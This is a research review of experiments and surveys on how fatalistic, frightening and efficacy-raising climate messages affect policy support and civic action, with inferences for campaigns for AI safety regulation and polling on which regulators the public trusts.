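Political scientists at the University of Louisville ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether fatalistic talk weakens support for a law. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans a description of the climate provisions of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. The basic description mentioned $369 billion in funding, rebates for electric cars and heat pumps, and tax credits for rooftop solar panels. It said the provisions could help the United States cut its carbon emissions 40% from 2005 levels by the end of the decade.

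The researchers also wrote a fatalistic preamble. The preamble called climate change the defining crisis of our time and warned that it "may soon outpace our ability to adapt". It then blamed rising temperatures and seas for natural disasters, food and water shortages, conflict and terrorism, and ended with "a mass extinction of our own making". To test the effect of party, a separate version of the description credited the law to President Biden, environmental groups, labor advocates and leading Democrats in Congress.

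The fatalistic message lowered support for the law among independents, but the researchers reported no such drop among Democrats or Republicans. The party version lowered support among both Republicans and independents. Independents may have been easier to persuade because they had no party position to guide them. But the fatalistic message's effect in one group out of three could also be due to chance. Even if the message had no effect, at least one group would cross the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

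It is also debatable whether the preamble was fatalistic. It described a runaway problem but did not suggest that officials would waste the money or that the law would fail, and the description of the law was fairly hopeful. Independents who read it might have concluded that the law was too small for the problem, or they might have found "mass extinction" overblown and rated the law lower as a result. One of the five statements about the law that people were asked to respond to, that it does not do enough to reduce the threat, is close to what a fatalist believes. The researchers left it out of the analysis because its double negative had probably confused people. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that gloomy framing can somewhat reduce support for a law, but weak evidence about why.

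In an earlier project at Louisville, Buckley, Clayton and colleagues studied the persuasive power of *Don't Look Up*, a film about government failure in which politicians dismiss an approaching comet. They found only limited evidence that cultural narratives shape attitudes to climate change (*Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion*, 2023).

### People who think nothing can stop it

Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, studied the belief that climate change can't be stopped, using two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behavior and more willing to pay to address it. The opposite was true of people who thought it was unstoppable. Fatalism also seemed to weaken the link between seeing a danger and acting on it, as Witte's model of fear predicts.

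These are correlations, and unwillingness to act or pay could easily cause the fatalism. Someone who does not want a higher electricity bill has a motive to decide that it is too late to act. Mayer and Smith also measured what people would do or pay themselves, and a fatalist who refuses to pay might still say they support a law that someone else pays for.

Another survey suggests that fatalism may not be the most damaging excuse for inaction. In *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) asked 1,580 Americans about 48 statements reflecting 12 common arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it, including "doomism", the argument that it is too late. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they singled out the beliefs most closely tied to low support for climate policy. The strongest link was with "whataboutism",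 the view that the United States should not cut emissions while countries such as China build coal plants, though only about a third of respondents held it. They also named the beliefs that policy should rely on voluntary measures and that climate policy threatens social justice, but did not name doomism.

The argument about China also appears in debates over AI policy, in two forms. One is that it is unfair for the United States to hold back its own companies while a rival does nothing. The other is that holding them back is pointless because the rival will build the dangerous model anyway. Only the second is fatalistic, but people who hold either view may oppose a testing rule, and a poll that asked only whether it was "too late" to control AI would miss them. This survey was also correlational, so some respondents may have disliked climate policy first and adopted the argument about China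 later to justify their view.

### Frightening messages

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest experiment on doom messages, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a doom message, which told people that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for nine policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, participants did a deliberately dull task, searching pages of numbers, and the team paid to plant a tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

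The doom message raised people's willingness to share by 12.1% (94% credible interval 9.8 to 14.6), the most of the 11 messages. It had no clear effect on average support for climate policies, and it reduced the number of trees people earned. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, it also lowered policy support. These people were a minority, since average belief was about 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, but a campaign would most need to persuade them.

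The doom message was one of four that reduced tree planting, and at least two of the others were not messages of despair. One asked people to write a letter to a child, to be read decades later, about what they had done for the planet. It raised policy support more than any other intervention (by 2.6%) but still reduced tree planting. So did a flier inviting people to work together. Fatalism therefore does not neatly explain the tree result, although members of the team suggested in Scientific American that individual action may seem futile to people who have just been reminded how much is at stake.

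The four interventions took the most time, so people may have had less patience left for the number-searching task. Some of the negative effects remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, so impatience may not explain everything. But the experiment is poor evidence that doom makes people feel helpless. Searching for numbers is also not much like politics, since a person might think eight trees are useless against global warming and still think a protest is worth attending.

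Two Spanish experiments varied how bad the predicted future was. For *The limits of alarm* (2026), Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia showed each of 3,019 people one of six climate forecasts in April 2024. The forecasts ranged from warming that stopped at 1.5°C, with 15% more extreme weather events, to 4°C of warming by 2100, with 200% more. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 their support for state spending on measures such as renewable energy plants and their willingness to accept higher taxes to fund them.

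The forecasts made no significant difference to either answer, on the left or the right. Support should have risen as the forecasts got worse if fear mobilized people, or fallen at 4°C if doom paralyzed them. Willingness to pay was slightly higher at both extremes than in the middle, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment, with 3,997 people in May and June 2025, held warming at 2.5°C and varied the type of disaster. Torrential rain, floods and heatwaves had no significant effect. Wildfires and droughts did, but in inconsistent directions.

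Rodon and colleagues suspect that forecasts for 2100 were too abstract and remote to influence anyone. People may also have needed to hear about the remedy. In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, the economist Stantcheva and co-authors found that videos explaining how climate policies work raised support for them, while videos only about the effects of climate change did not. Support depended partly on response efficacy, here the belief that a policy would actually reduce emissions.

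Fear and dread may also affect people differently. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a 2026 analysis, used data from 418 British participants in the 63-country experiment. After the main questions, they rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. The table shows the difference in support for climate policy associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each of four emotions, holding the other emotions and gender constant. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

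| Emotion | Difference in policy support (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | +0.20 | +0.02 to +0.39 |
| Dread | −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| Helplessness | +0.11 | −0.06 to +0.27 |
| Hope | +0.04 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The suggested explanation is that dread is fear so intense that people defend themselves against it instead of acting. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis covered ten emotions and three outcomes, so about one or two of the 30 possible links would look significant by chance alone. None of the emotions clearly predicted tree planting. The participants had also just read one of the 12 texts in the larger experiment, which the analysis did not account for. Helplessness, rather than dread, is the feeling closest to fatalism, and people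 who felt helpless were no less supportive of climate policy than anyone else.

### Messages about futility

Two newer trials address doom narratives more directly. *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) is a registered plan to survey 10,000 American adults. Some would read scientific projections of the effects of climate change. Others would read the same projections along with forecasts of economic and population growth, which make the future look less like a collapse. The survey would measure support for policies ranging from product labels to a ban on fossil fuels, and participants would make a real choice between keeping a bonus and spending it to cut emissions. The planned sample is large enough to reliably detect differences of about 4 percentage points from the comparison groups.

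Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*, expected forecasts of growth to reduce support for the more extreme measures. That would suggest that a bleak view of the future makes people want more drastic action, contrary to the usual worry that it discourages them. They note that people who think collapse is inevitable might endorse extreme policies or disengage altogether. Their February 2026 presentation gave preliminary patterns from about 6,000 respondents but did not report the effects of the information.

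The trial may not settle the question even when the results arrive, because of how the team identifies "doomers". A doomer in this study expects worse climate impacts and also thinks that world population or income per person will fall a lot by 2100. A person can be this pessimistic without being a fatalist. The presentation also cites a finding that about 60% of people in high-income countries think climate change will probably cause human extinction if nothing is done to limit it. Because that prediction depends on inaction, people who believe it have a strong reason to want something done.

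*Wired to fail?* describes the other trial, a randomized experiment planned for spring 2026 on the popular idea that evolution left people unable to deal with distant, abstract threats. One group reads a text promoting this idea, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. The researchers then measure fatalism, collective efficacy, policy support and intentions to act. The abstract for an August 2026 conference reports no results. This is the climate experiment most relevant to AI, because "people are not built to deal with this" closely resembles "government will never keep up with this".

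Evidence about doubt in government itself comes from a much smaller study. In *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition*, researchers followed a group of citizens who met repeatedly to learn about and discuss cutting net carbon emissions to zero. People tended to become more pessimistic as they learned more about the challenges. The researchers suggest that many did not trust the state to take the necessary steps and also realized that nobody else could. They inferred this from the discussions without asking participants directly, and they had too little data to test it statistically. If they are right, explaining to the public how hard AI is to regulate could increase doubt that government can do it.

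Distrust of government could change how people see the danger itself. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) presents a formal model in which people's beliefs about climate change depend partly on how much they trust government. Trust would not affect those beliefs if people had no stake in what they believed. Believing in a disaster that nobody will prevent is unpleasant, so some people may prefer to doubt it. A survey would then count them as unconcerned, even though they started out resigned.

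### From climate to AI

Climate policy is far more partisan in the United States than AI policy. In an October 2022 poll that Burke reports in *New Polling Shows Partisan Divide on Urgency of Climate Change*, 87% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans called climate change a crisis. The gap was 57 points, compared with 13 to 22 points in the 2026 polls on whether AI needs more regulation. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain why the climate gap is so much larger.

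This could make fatalistic messages more powerful on AI. In the Louisville experiment, they swayed independents, and on AI many Democrats and Republicans, like independents, have no firm party line to follow. But the same experiment suggests that AI rules could lose support if they become associated with a party, since crediting a law to Democrats lowered support among Republicans and independents.

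AI also develops faster than the climate changes. People can already see what AI systems do, while a forecast for 2100 is easy to ignore. This may be why a message about deceptive election campaigns raised support for halting AI when Spanish climate forecasts had no effect. The speed of AI also makes it more believable that action will come too late. A climate law passed five years late still prevents some warming, because every ton of carbon adds to it, but an AI testing rule passed that late can do nothing about dangerous models people have already downloaded, although it can still cover later ones. Climate campaigners can always truthfully say that there is something left to save, which may be harder to say about AI if people fear a single irreversible disaster.

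Finally, AI rules would place much less of a burden on households than climate policies do. Much of the climate evidence is about willingness to pay, and even the policy questions in the 63-country experiment included taxes on fuel, air travel and meat. Safety tests would mainly cost companies, so fatalism probably reduces support for AI rules less than the link Mayer and Smith found would suggest. Action is different because someone who has given up on climate politics can still insulate the house or eat less beef and feel that it counts, while almost everything an ordinary person can do about AI safety goes through politics.

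## Political efficacy, participation and messages that try to raise it

In a national survey cited in *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), 28% of registered voters were willing to contact government officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year. When Page and colleagues asked 500 young adults why they had never pushed for a policy change, the most common answer was that it would make no difference.

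The answer "it would make no difference" suggests low external efficacy, meaning doubt that government listens. If this doubt is what holds people back, a campaign that reduced it should produce more calls and letters, and might do the same for AI safety rules. But the answer is also a socially acceptable excuse for not making the effort, so people's own explanations are weak evidence.

### Which comes first

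Politically active people may have high efficacy because it led them to participate, or because participating raised it. Panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, can help separate these explanations. If efficacy leads to participation, people who had higher efficacy in the first survey should be more active in the second than people who were equally active at first but had lower efficacy.

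*Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy* (Alscher and Costa, 2025) reports such a study of 444 German pupils, who were about 13 at the start. The table shows its result and some of the earlier panels it reviews.

| People surveyed | Time between surveys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German adults | Three and seven years | Internal efficacy predicted conventional participation |
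| American adults | A few months | Internal efficacy predicted participation, but external efficacy did not |
| German pupils | One year | Internal efficacy predicted petitions, protests and boycotts, but taking part did not predict efficacy |
| Czech adolescents | 18 months | Protesting predicted higher internal and lower external efficacy |
| Chilean national sample | One year | Taking part in a movement did not predict belief in the group's efficacy |

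Internal efficacy, or confidence in one's own political ability, has been the better predictor of participation, but it does not predict every kind. Reichert (2016), in *How Internal Political Efficacy Translates Political Knowledge Into Political Participation*, found that among German adults it had a direct effect on conventional participation but not on voting or unconventional participation.

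External efficacy is closer to what Americans doubt about their government, but there is less sign that it leads people to act. One possible reason is that some people who think politicians never listen stay at home, while others march because they think writing letters is useless. The survey questions are also about politicians in general, and someone with a low opinion of politicians might still think it's worth calling them before a close vote on a particular bill.

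The Czech result suggests that taking part can lower external efficacy, presumably because some of the young protesters saw politicians ignore them. But panel studies cannot rule out other causes. A growing interest in politics, for example, could make a person both more confident and more active. Teenagers, who mostly cannot vote, are also a poor guide to whether adults will write to a senator. Researchers have to raise efficacy in a randomly chosen group to find out whether doing so makes people act.

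### Facts about a law and a story about a march

Page and colleagues did this with 5,879 Americans between November 2022 and March 2023, soon after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in the country's history. They recruited only people who thought humans cause most climate change and did not know the government had made substantial progress on it that year.

All the participants learned about rising temperatures and emissions targets. Two-thirds also watched a video explaining how far the new law would cut emissions and how much would remain to be done. Half of those then watched a five-minute cartoon. The researchers wrote it, and it cost about $11,000 to produce.

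In the cartoon, a young woman named Annie loses her dog in a heatwave. She is angry and has no hope that the government will act, until an elderly man organizing a climate march reminds her that citizens' movements won women the vote. Annie recruits marchers, thousands of people come, and her television interview airs nationwide. The government then passes a climate bill. The cartoon was presented as fiction and never named the real law.

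The table shows what the facts changed, and what the story changed on top of the facts.

| Outcome | Without facts or story | Effect of the facts | Added effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that government responds to citizens | – | +0.07 SD | +0.51 SD |
| Similar beliefs one to four days later | – | No lasting effect | +0.20 SD |
| Donation to climate groups from a possible $80 | $14.94 | None detected | +$2.88 (19%) |
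| Donation to climate lobbying from a possible $100, days later | $8.55 | None detected | +$1.41 (16%) |
| Clicked on a map of climate marches | About 8% | None detected | +4.3 points (54%) |
| Clicked through to email Congress | 15% | None detected | None detected |
| Downloaded a guide to contacting legislators, days later | 21% | None detected | None detected |

The donations were real, but only one randomly chosen participant in each survey received the bonus and had to give any of it away. The later survey came from a different researcher's account and was described as a study of political activity in general. No participant indicated that they had connected the two surveys, so the lasting effects are unlikely to come from people trying to please the researchers.

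The facts about the law may even have made people complacent. They made participants happier and more peaceful, and lowered their desire for further government action by 0.11 standard deviations (SD). The story raised that desire by 0.16 SD and made people sadder, angrier and more motivated. News that a government has passed an AI law could likewise reassure people who might otherwise have campaigned for a stronger one.

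An increase of 0.51 SD is large for a five-minute cartoon, but it measures agreement with general statements. Page and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance that Congress would pass a climate bill if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives about it, and if 10% did. People who had seen neither video thought the additional contacts would raise the chance by about 9 percentage points. The cartoon added only 0.9 points to that. So it made people much more willing to agree that government listens, but hardly changed how much they thought contacting Congress achieves.

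If people decided whether to campaign by calculating the odds, such a small change would rarely change their decision, so the story probably worked partly through emotion. Its effects on action shrank most when the researchers controlled for both efficacy beliefs and feelings of motivation. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not vary either one separately.

The most discouraging result for AI safety rules is that viewers were no more likely to email Congress, even though they came to rate calls and emails as more effective. The true effect on clicking through to the email page could be an increase or decrease of up to 2.3 points. The sample was unusually receptive, with 59% Democrats and 9% Republicans, and most participants were already worried about the climate. The experiment therefore shows how to move people who already agree with a cause, which is still useful for AI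 because most Americans already want more regulation.

### Whether the story misleads people

The cartoon suggests that marches produce laws, though it does not present Annie's march as a real event. Page and colleagues cite evidence for a weaker claim. In experiments below the national level, messages from citizens, or information about constituents' opinions, changed how some legislators voted. That is far from showing that a march can get a major bill through Congress.

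The story also follows a single successful campaign, so viewers can't learn from it how many campaigns fail or that a bill can pass for reasons unrelated to protest.

But most participants may have started out too pessimistic. Before reading the story, only 18% at least somewhat agreed that the US government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change. If such pressure does sometimes work, the story could have made people's beliefs more accurate even though it exaggerated. It could also have made them too optimistic, depending on how much pressure affects Congress, which the experiment did not measure.

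It also cannot show that fiction was necessary. The factual video mentioned "years of advocacy" but was mainly about spending and emissions, while the cartoon was about a person who took action. A true story about campaigners, including what they failed to get, might have worked just as well. A campaign for AI rules would most need a test comparing a true story with a fictional one, because if the true story worked as well, the campaign would not have to invent a victory.

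### Hope that people argue with

Vivid stories do not always work. In an experiment reported in *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions*, 903 British adults read short fiction about people with environmentally friendly habits. Support for climate policy and intentions to act rose more when the characters wanted to help the environment than when they wanted status or better health.

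*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report describing a good and a bad climate future. Others read about the same futures in AI-written letters, presented as coming from either a stranger in 2050 or their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations. They also made the good future seem less likely. The results might differ from those for Annie's story because the letters described what life would be like, whereas her story showed someone changing things, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

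Hopeful messages may be especially unconvincing to people who doubt government. Troy, Norman and colleagues (*Can you picture it?*, 2024) gave each of 382 American adults one of four blog posts at random. One described a bright 2040 in which people had come together, banned the burning of fossil fuels and reformed farming. Another described a dark 2040 in which they had failed. A third combined the two, and the fourth was about handwashing. None of the climate posts clearly changed people's intentions to act.

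Readers argued more with the bright future post than with the handwashing post (3.57 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale), as might be expected, since few people object to handwashing. But the difference appeared only among readers who already had a low or average opinion of government's responsiveness and performance. In the researchers' analysis, arguing more with the post went with slightly weaker intentions to act.

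The average rating of government was 3.2 out of 7, so even readers who gave an average rating were doubtful. The study had only about 95 people per post, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it also holds for AI, a message promising that government will make AI safe would meet the most resistance from the people it is meant to reassure.

### Two large American trials

Larger experiments give a better idea of what short messages can do. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations.

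In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages meant to get people to act. They tested them on 31,324 Americans and compared them with a video on tying knots. One of the most effective messages combined collective efficacy with emotional rewards. It gave people reasons to think that letters, donations and marches work, then asked them to recall or imagine the warm feelings and friendships that come from taking part.

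This message raised an index of public advocacy, such as joining marches and sharing information, by 10 points out of 100. It raised political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by 6 points. Much of this advocacy was promised or self-reported. Other messages did best on the two acts the researchers could observe, which were donating and writing a letter that the researchers delivered. An appeal to patriotism increased letter writing the most. In the comparison group, 41% wrote a letter, and the published odds ratio implies about 47% did after the patriotic appeal. An appeal to the purity of America's natural wonders raised donations the most.

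Messages can sometimes increase donations, although Voelkel and colleagues found none that did. In the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, no message got people to do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted. Goldwert and colleagues detected no effect after two weeks, but only a quarter of participants answered the second survey.

A large share of people in the experiment wrote a letter even without a persuasive message, while only 8% of voters say they contacted an official about the climate in a year. People in the experiment could write their letter on the spot and leave the delivery to someone else. In Page and colleagues' study, where people had to go to another website to send an email, only 15% clicked through. The samples and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but making an action easy may matter as much as persuading people that it works.

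Goldwert and Vlasceanu report a supplementary experiment, with just under 2,000 people, that tested the two parts of the efficacy message (that action works and that it can be enjoyable) separately and together. On a 100-point scale, the combined message raised intentions to join a climate march by about 8 points, while neither part had a clear effect alone. Intentions to leave banks that fund fossil fuels rose by about 4 points with the efficacy part alone and about 8 with both. Believing that action works seems to help, but people also respond to the prospect of enjoying it.

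However, the efficacy message is a poor example of honest messaging. People who doubted that donating to activists was effective read "Wrong!" and then "Activism works!" The text also called the power of a marching group "inexhaustible". It credited the Sunrise Movement, an activist group, with advancing climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act, but didn't explain how much difference the group had made. The trial therefore measured the effect of an exaggerated message. A more careful version might have a smaller effect, or it might work better on people inclined to argue back.

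Longer programs may achieve more than a few minutes of reading. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action had a 34% higher rate of civic and political acts than the control group, counting reading and talking about climate change as acts. They recorded at least one act on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 days in the control group. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a six-week course in the Netherlands, but it compared only 31 students who took the course with 27 who did not.

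### What people think others want

The efficacy message also told people that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly actions, though many assume the figure is 60%. According to research that Page and colleagues cite, Americans also underestimate support for climate policy. People who think they are in a minority may keep quiet, so learning that most others agree could encourage them to speak up.

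Telling people that many others are taking action could also discourage them from joining. Page and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which people became less likely to join a political action when they expected more strangers to take part, perhaps because they felt less needed. "Most people agree with you" may therefore be a better message than "most people are already acting", although the two are easy to confuse in a slogan.

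Goldwert and colleagues' trial cannot show how much the correction contributed, because the efficacy message contained so much else. Another of their messages, mostly about other people's views, reported that 57% of Americans were angry about climate inaction and that the anger was growing in both parties. Its effect on financial advocacy, which covers donations and moving money out of certain banks, was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

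A similar correction for AI could use the finding that 68% of Americans want more regulation, but it would help only if people guess too low. Someone who guessed 50% might find the figure encouraging, while someone who guessed 80% would learn that the cause is less popular than they thought. To test the correction, researchers would need to ask people for their guesses first, then give the true figure to a random half and see whether they write more letters than the rest.

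Politicians, like the public, can misjudge public opinion. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which policymakers underestimated their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because they heard more from conservatives and interest groups. If legislators misjudge opinion on AI in the same way, a letter is useful even from someone who thinks politicians care only about reelection, because the legislator learns what a voter wants.

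### When people hear the case against AI rules

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that campaigners can admit government's weaknesses without losing majority support. In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults in this University of Maryland survey read briefings on proposed AI rules, along with arguments for and against them that experts from each side had reviewed.

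The main proposal was a testing rule for AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring, banking or health care. Each argument against regulating such systems convinced 59–69% of respondents, while the arguments in favor convinced 77–84%. One argument against was that "the private sector can move faster than the government to address risks", which is a doubt about government's competence.

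In the end, 79% supported requiring the systems to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Also in 2025, 78% supported letting the government audit systems already in use and make companies fix any problems.

At least 59% found the argument about government's slowness convincing and 79% supported the government test, so at least 38% did both (59 + 79 − 100). Steven Kull, who directs the program, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without limits. Aghion and colleagues' theory of distrust predicts the same preference.

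The survey does not show how much the opposing arguments reduced support, because no randomly assigned group heard only the arguments in favor. People can also find an argument convincing without adopting it as their own view. The proposals were about systems that make decisions on jobs and loans, and people might be less confident that officials could test the most powerful AI models.

### Rules for honest messages

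The experiments support some advice for people campaigning for AI rules, but researchers have not tested all of it. All the experiments in the table are about climate change, so applying even the tested advice to AI is an inference.

| Rule | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name a real case in which citizens' pressure helped, as well as the law that resulted | Facts about a law did little for efficacy, while a fictional campaign and a message citing real ones increased some kinds of action | Partly tested, since the fiction invented a success and the other message exaggerated |
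| State what the case did not achieve | People who doubted government argued more with a bright future | Inference |
| Give one specific next step, and show someone taking it | The march story increased interest in marches but not emails to Congress | Inference from one experiment |
| Ask for the most important act first | Goldwert and colleagues varied the order of requests at random, and people did less as the list went on | Tested |
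| Say why taking part is rewarding, as well as why it works | The combined message raised march intentions, while neither part clearly did so alone | Tested for intentions |
| Admit the best arguments against the rule | Large majorities in the Maryland survey supported AI rules after hearing them | Inference |

The second rule matters most for people who doubt government. Stating a precedent's limits gives them less to argue with because it concedes part of their case. For AI, a good precedent would be a case where officials made a company change what it was doing, and the message should include how long that took and what the company got away with.

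If a state legislature were considering a testing rule, a message that followed these guidelines might read: "Last year, calls from voters helped save a bill on AI incident reports in this state. The final version was weaker than we wanted, and the agency still has too few staff. On Tuesday the committee votes on whether companies must test their models. Please call its chair today." These details are invented, and a real campaign would need evidence for each of them, especially the claim that calls made a difference. Without evidence for that claim, it could still say that the vote is close and that the chair has heard mostly from companies, provided that both are true.

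Such a message will probably excite people less than a promise of victory. A campaign that needs only a single burst of calls might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, and the trials so far give little reason not to. But AI rules need supporters through repeated votes, budget decisions and court cases, and people who expected to win easily may conclude from the first defeat that government never listens.

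## Which kinds of regulator people would trust

Campaigners can honestly reassure people who doubt government only if the regulator they propose could do its job. So it matters both which regulators people would trust and whether those regulators would deserve that trust. Surveys show fairly clearly that people care more about what an AI rule is for than about who writes it, and that they prefer independent experts to both government and companies when pollsters offer them that choice. Whether a body of independent experts would work depends on details the surveys leave out, such as who pays its members.

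### Choosing between proposals

When a pollster asks whether government or companies should regulate AI, the answer may depend on what people imagine each would do. A conjoint experiment avoids some of this problem by specifying several features of a proposal at once and varying them at random. Lundgren and Tallberg included one in their seven-country survey, in which people compared pairs of proposals like this one:

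| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A single choice can't show whether someone liked a proposal's purpose, its author or its level. But a computer set these features at random, so across all 256,302 proposals, the safety and innovation proposals had the same mix of authors and levels. If people chose safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

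People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points is about four times the gap between government and companies, or between international and national rules.

All these gaps somewhat understate people's preferences, because the two proposals in a pair sometimes shared a feature, which then could not affect the choice. For example, they had the same purpose about 43% of the time. The published figures imply that when the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose government over companies only 52% or 53% of the time.

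The next table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that people would choose a proposal. A minus sign means they preferred the alternative, and italics mark differences that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
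| China | *1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | *3.0* | *1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | *−3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | *0.4* |

Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation by companies, while people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private regulation because publics favor non-state bodies where states are less equipped to govern complex technologies. The research they cite supports this only loosely, because it covers foreign aid and government programs in Uganda. Relative trust may also matter, since people in most of the seven countries trusted technology companies more than their government, and the gap was especially large in India and South Africa.

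Americans in this experiment still leaned toward government over companies, so low confidence in government does not by itself make people prefer companies. Across the seven countries, even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government. The preference is not very firm, though. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of comparisons than in the first, so some people may have formed it while taking the survey. On AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and companies.

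Americans cared far more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it. The published estimates imply that they would choose a national safety rule written by companies about 57% of the time against a randomly generated rival, and a national innovation rule written by government only about 43% of the time. But participants were told what each rule would strengthen and had no reason to question it. In real politics, many people would doubt that a safety rule written by AI companies would make anyone safer.

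The experiment also covered only who would develop a rule, and someone might want officials to write a testing rule but somebody else to carry out the tests. Few people's support depended heavily on who wrote the rule. Company proposals averaged just 0.07 points lower than government proposals on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

Policymakers may misjudge these preferences if they rely on the opinions of people like themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with those who had none of these. The first group's preference for government was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker.

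### The appeal of independent experts

Several American pollsters have offered independent experts as an option, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,036 people how much they trusted each of several groups to ensure that AI has proper guardrails. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey that asked who should test AI systems before release.

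| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |
| Fathom | Trusted to ensure proper guardrails | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Vigers and Lall | Should test systems before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |

Experts came first each time, but the percentages are not comparable across rows because Navigator's respondents had to name favorites, while Fathom's could trust as many groups as they liked. That probably explains much of the difference in the figures for companies. In Navigator's poll, another 21% chose an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations.

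Fathom found that 35% of the public trusts elected officials in Washington to govern AI and 42% trusts federal agencies, so people seem slightly more willing to trust agencies than politicians. Fathom's summary describes the 35% figure as trust in the federal government. The new agency in Navigator's question, which the pollster compared to the Food and Drug Administration, may also have benefited from having no record yet.

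Trust in experts also varied less by party. In Fathom's survey, 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted experts, while 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted federal agencies. The smaller gap matters for a regulator that has to last through changes of president, because Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in government on AI has moved in opposite directions since 2024.

People may want different bodies to do different jobs. When Gallup asked who should create the rules, 54% said the government and 53% said companies working together, while only 16% said each company should write its own. Experts had a clear lead only on testing, where 72% chose them and 48% chose the government. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people must have wanted both experts and officials to check companies.

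Fathom has an interest in these results because it promotes "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI systems. Its question described the experts as including people "from groups representing the public interest", which makes them sound more appealing. But Navigator and Gallup also found that people preferred experts, so the result does not depend on Fathom's wording. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a later Fathom survey in which people also trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies.

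A bigger problem is that the questions did not specify who would appoint the "independent experts", who would pay them, or whether they could stop a company from releasing a model. One Ohio voter in Fathom's focus groups wanted an "independent company that is looking out for our best interest, something like that". Each respondent could picture their own ideal experts, so a real body that had a budget and had made a few controversial decisions would probably be less popular.

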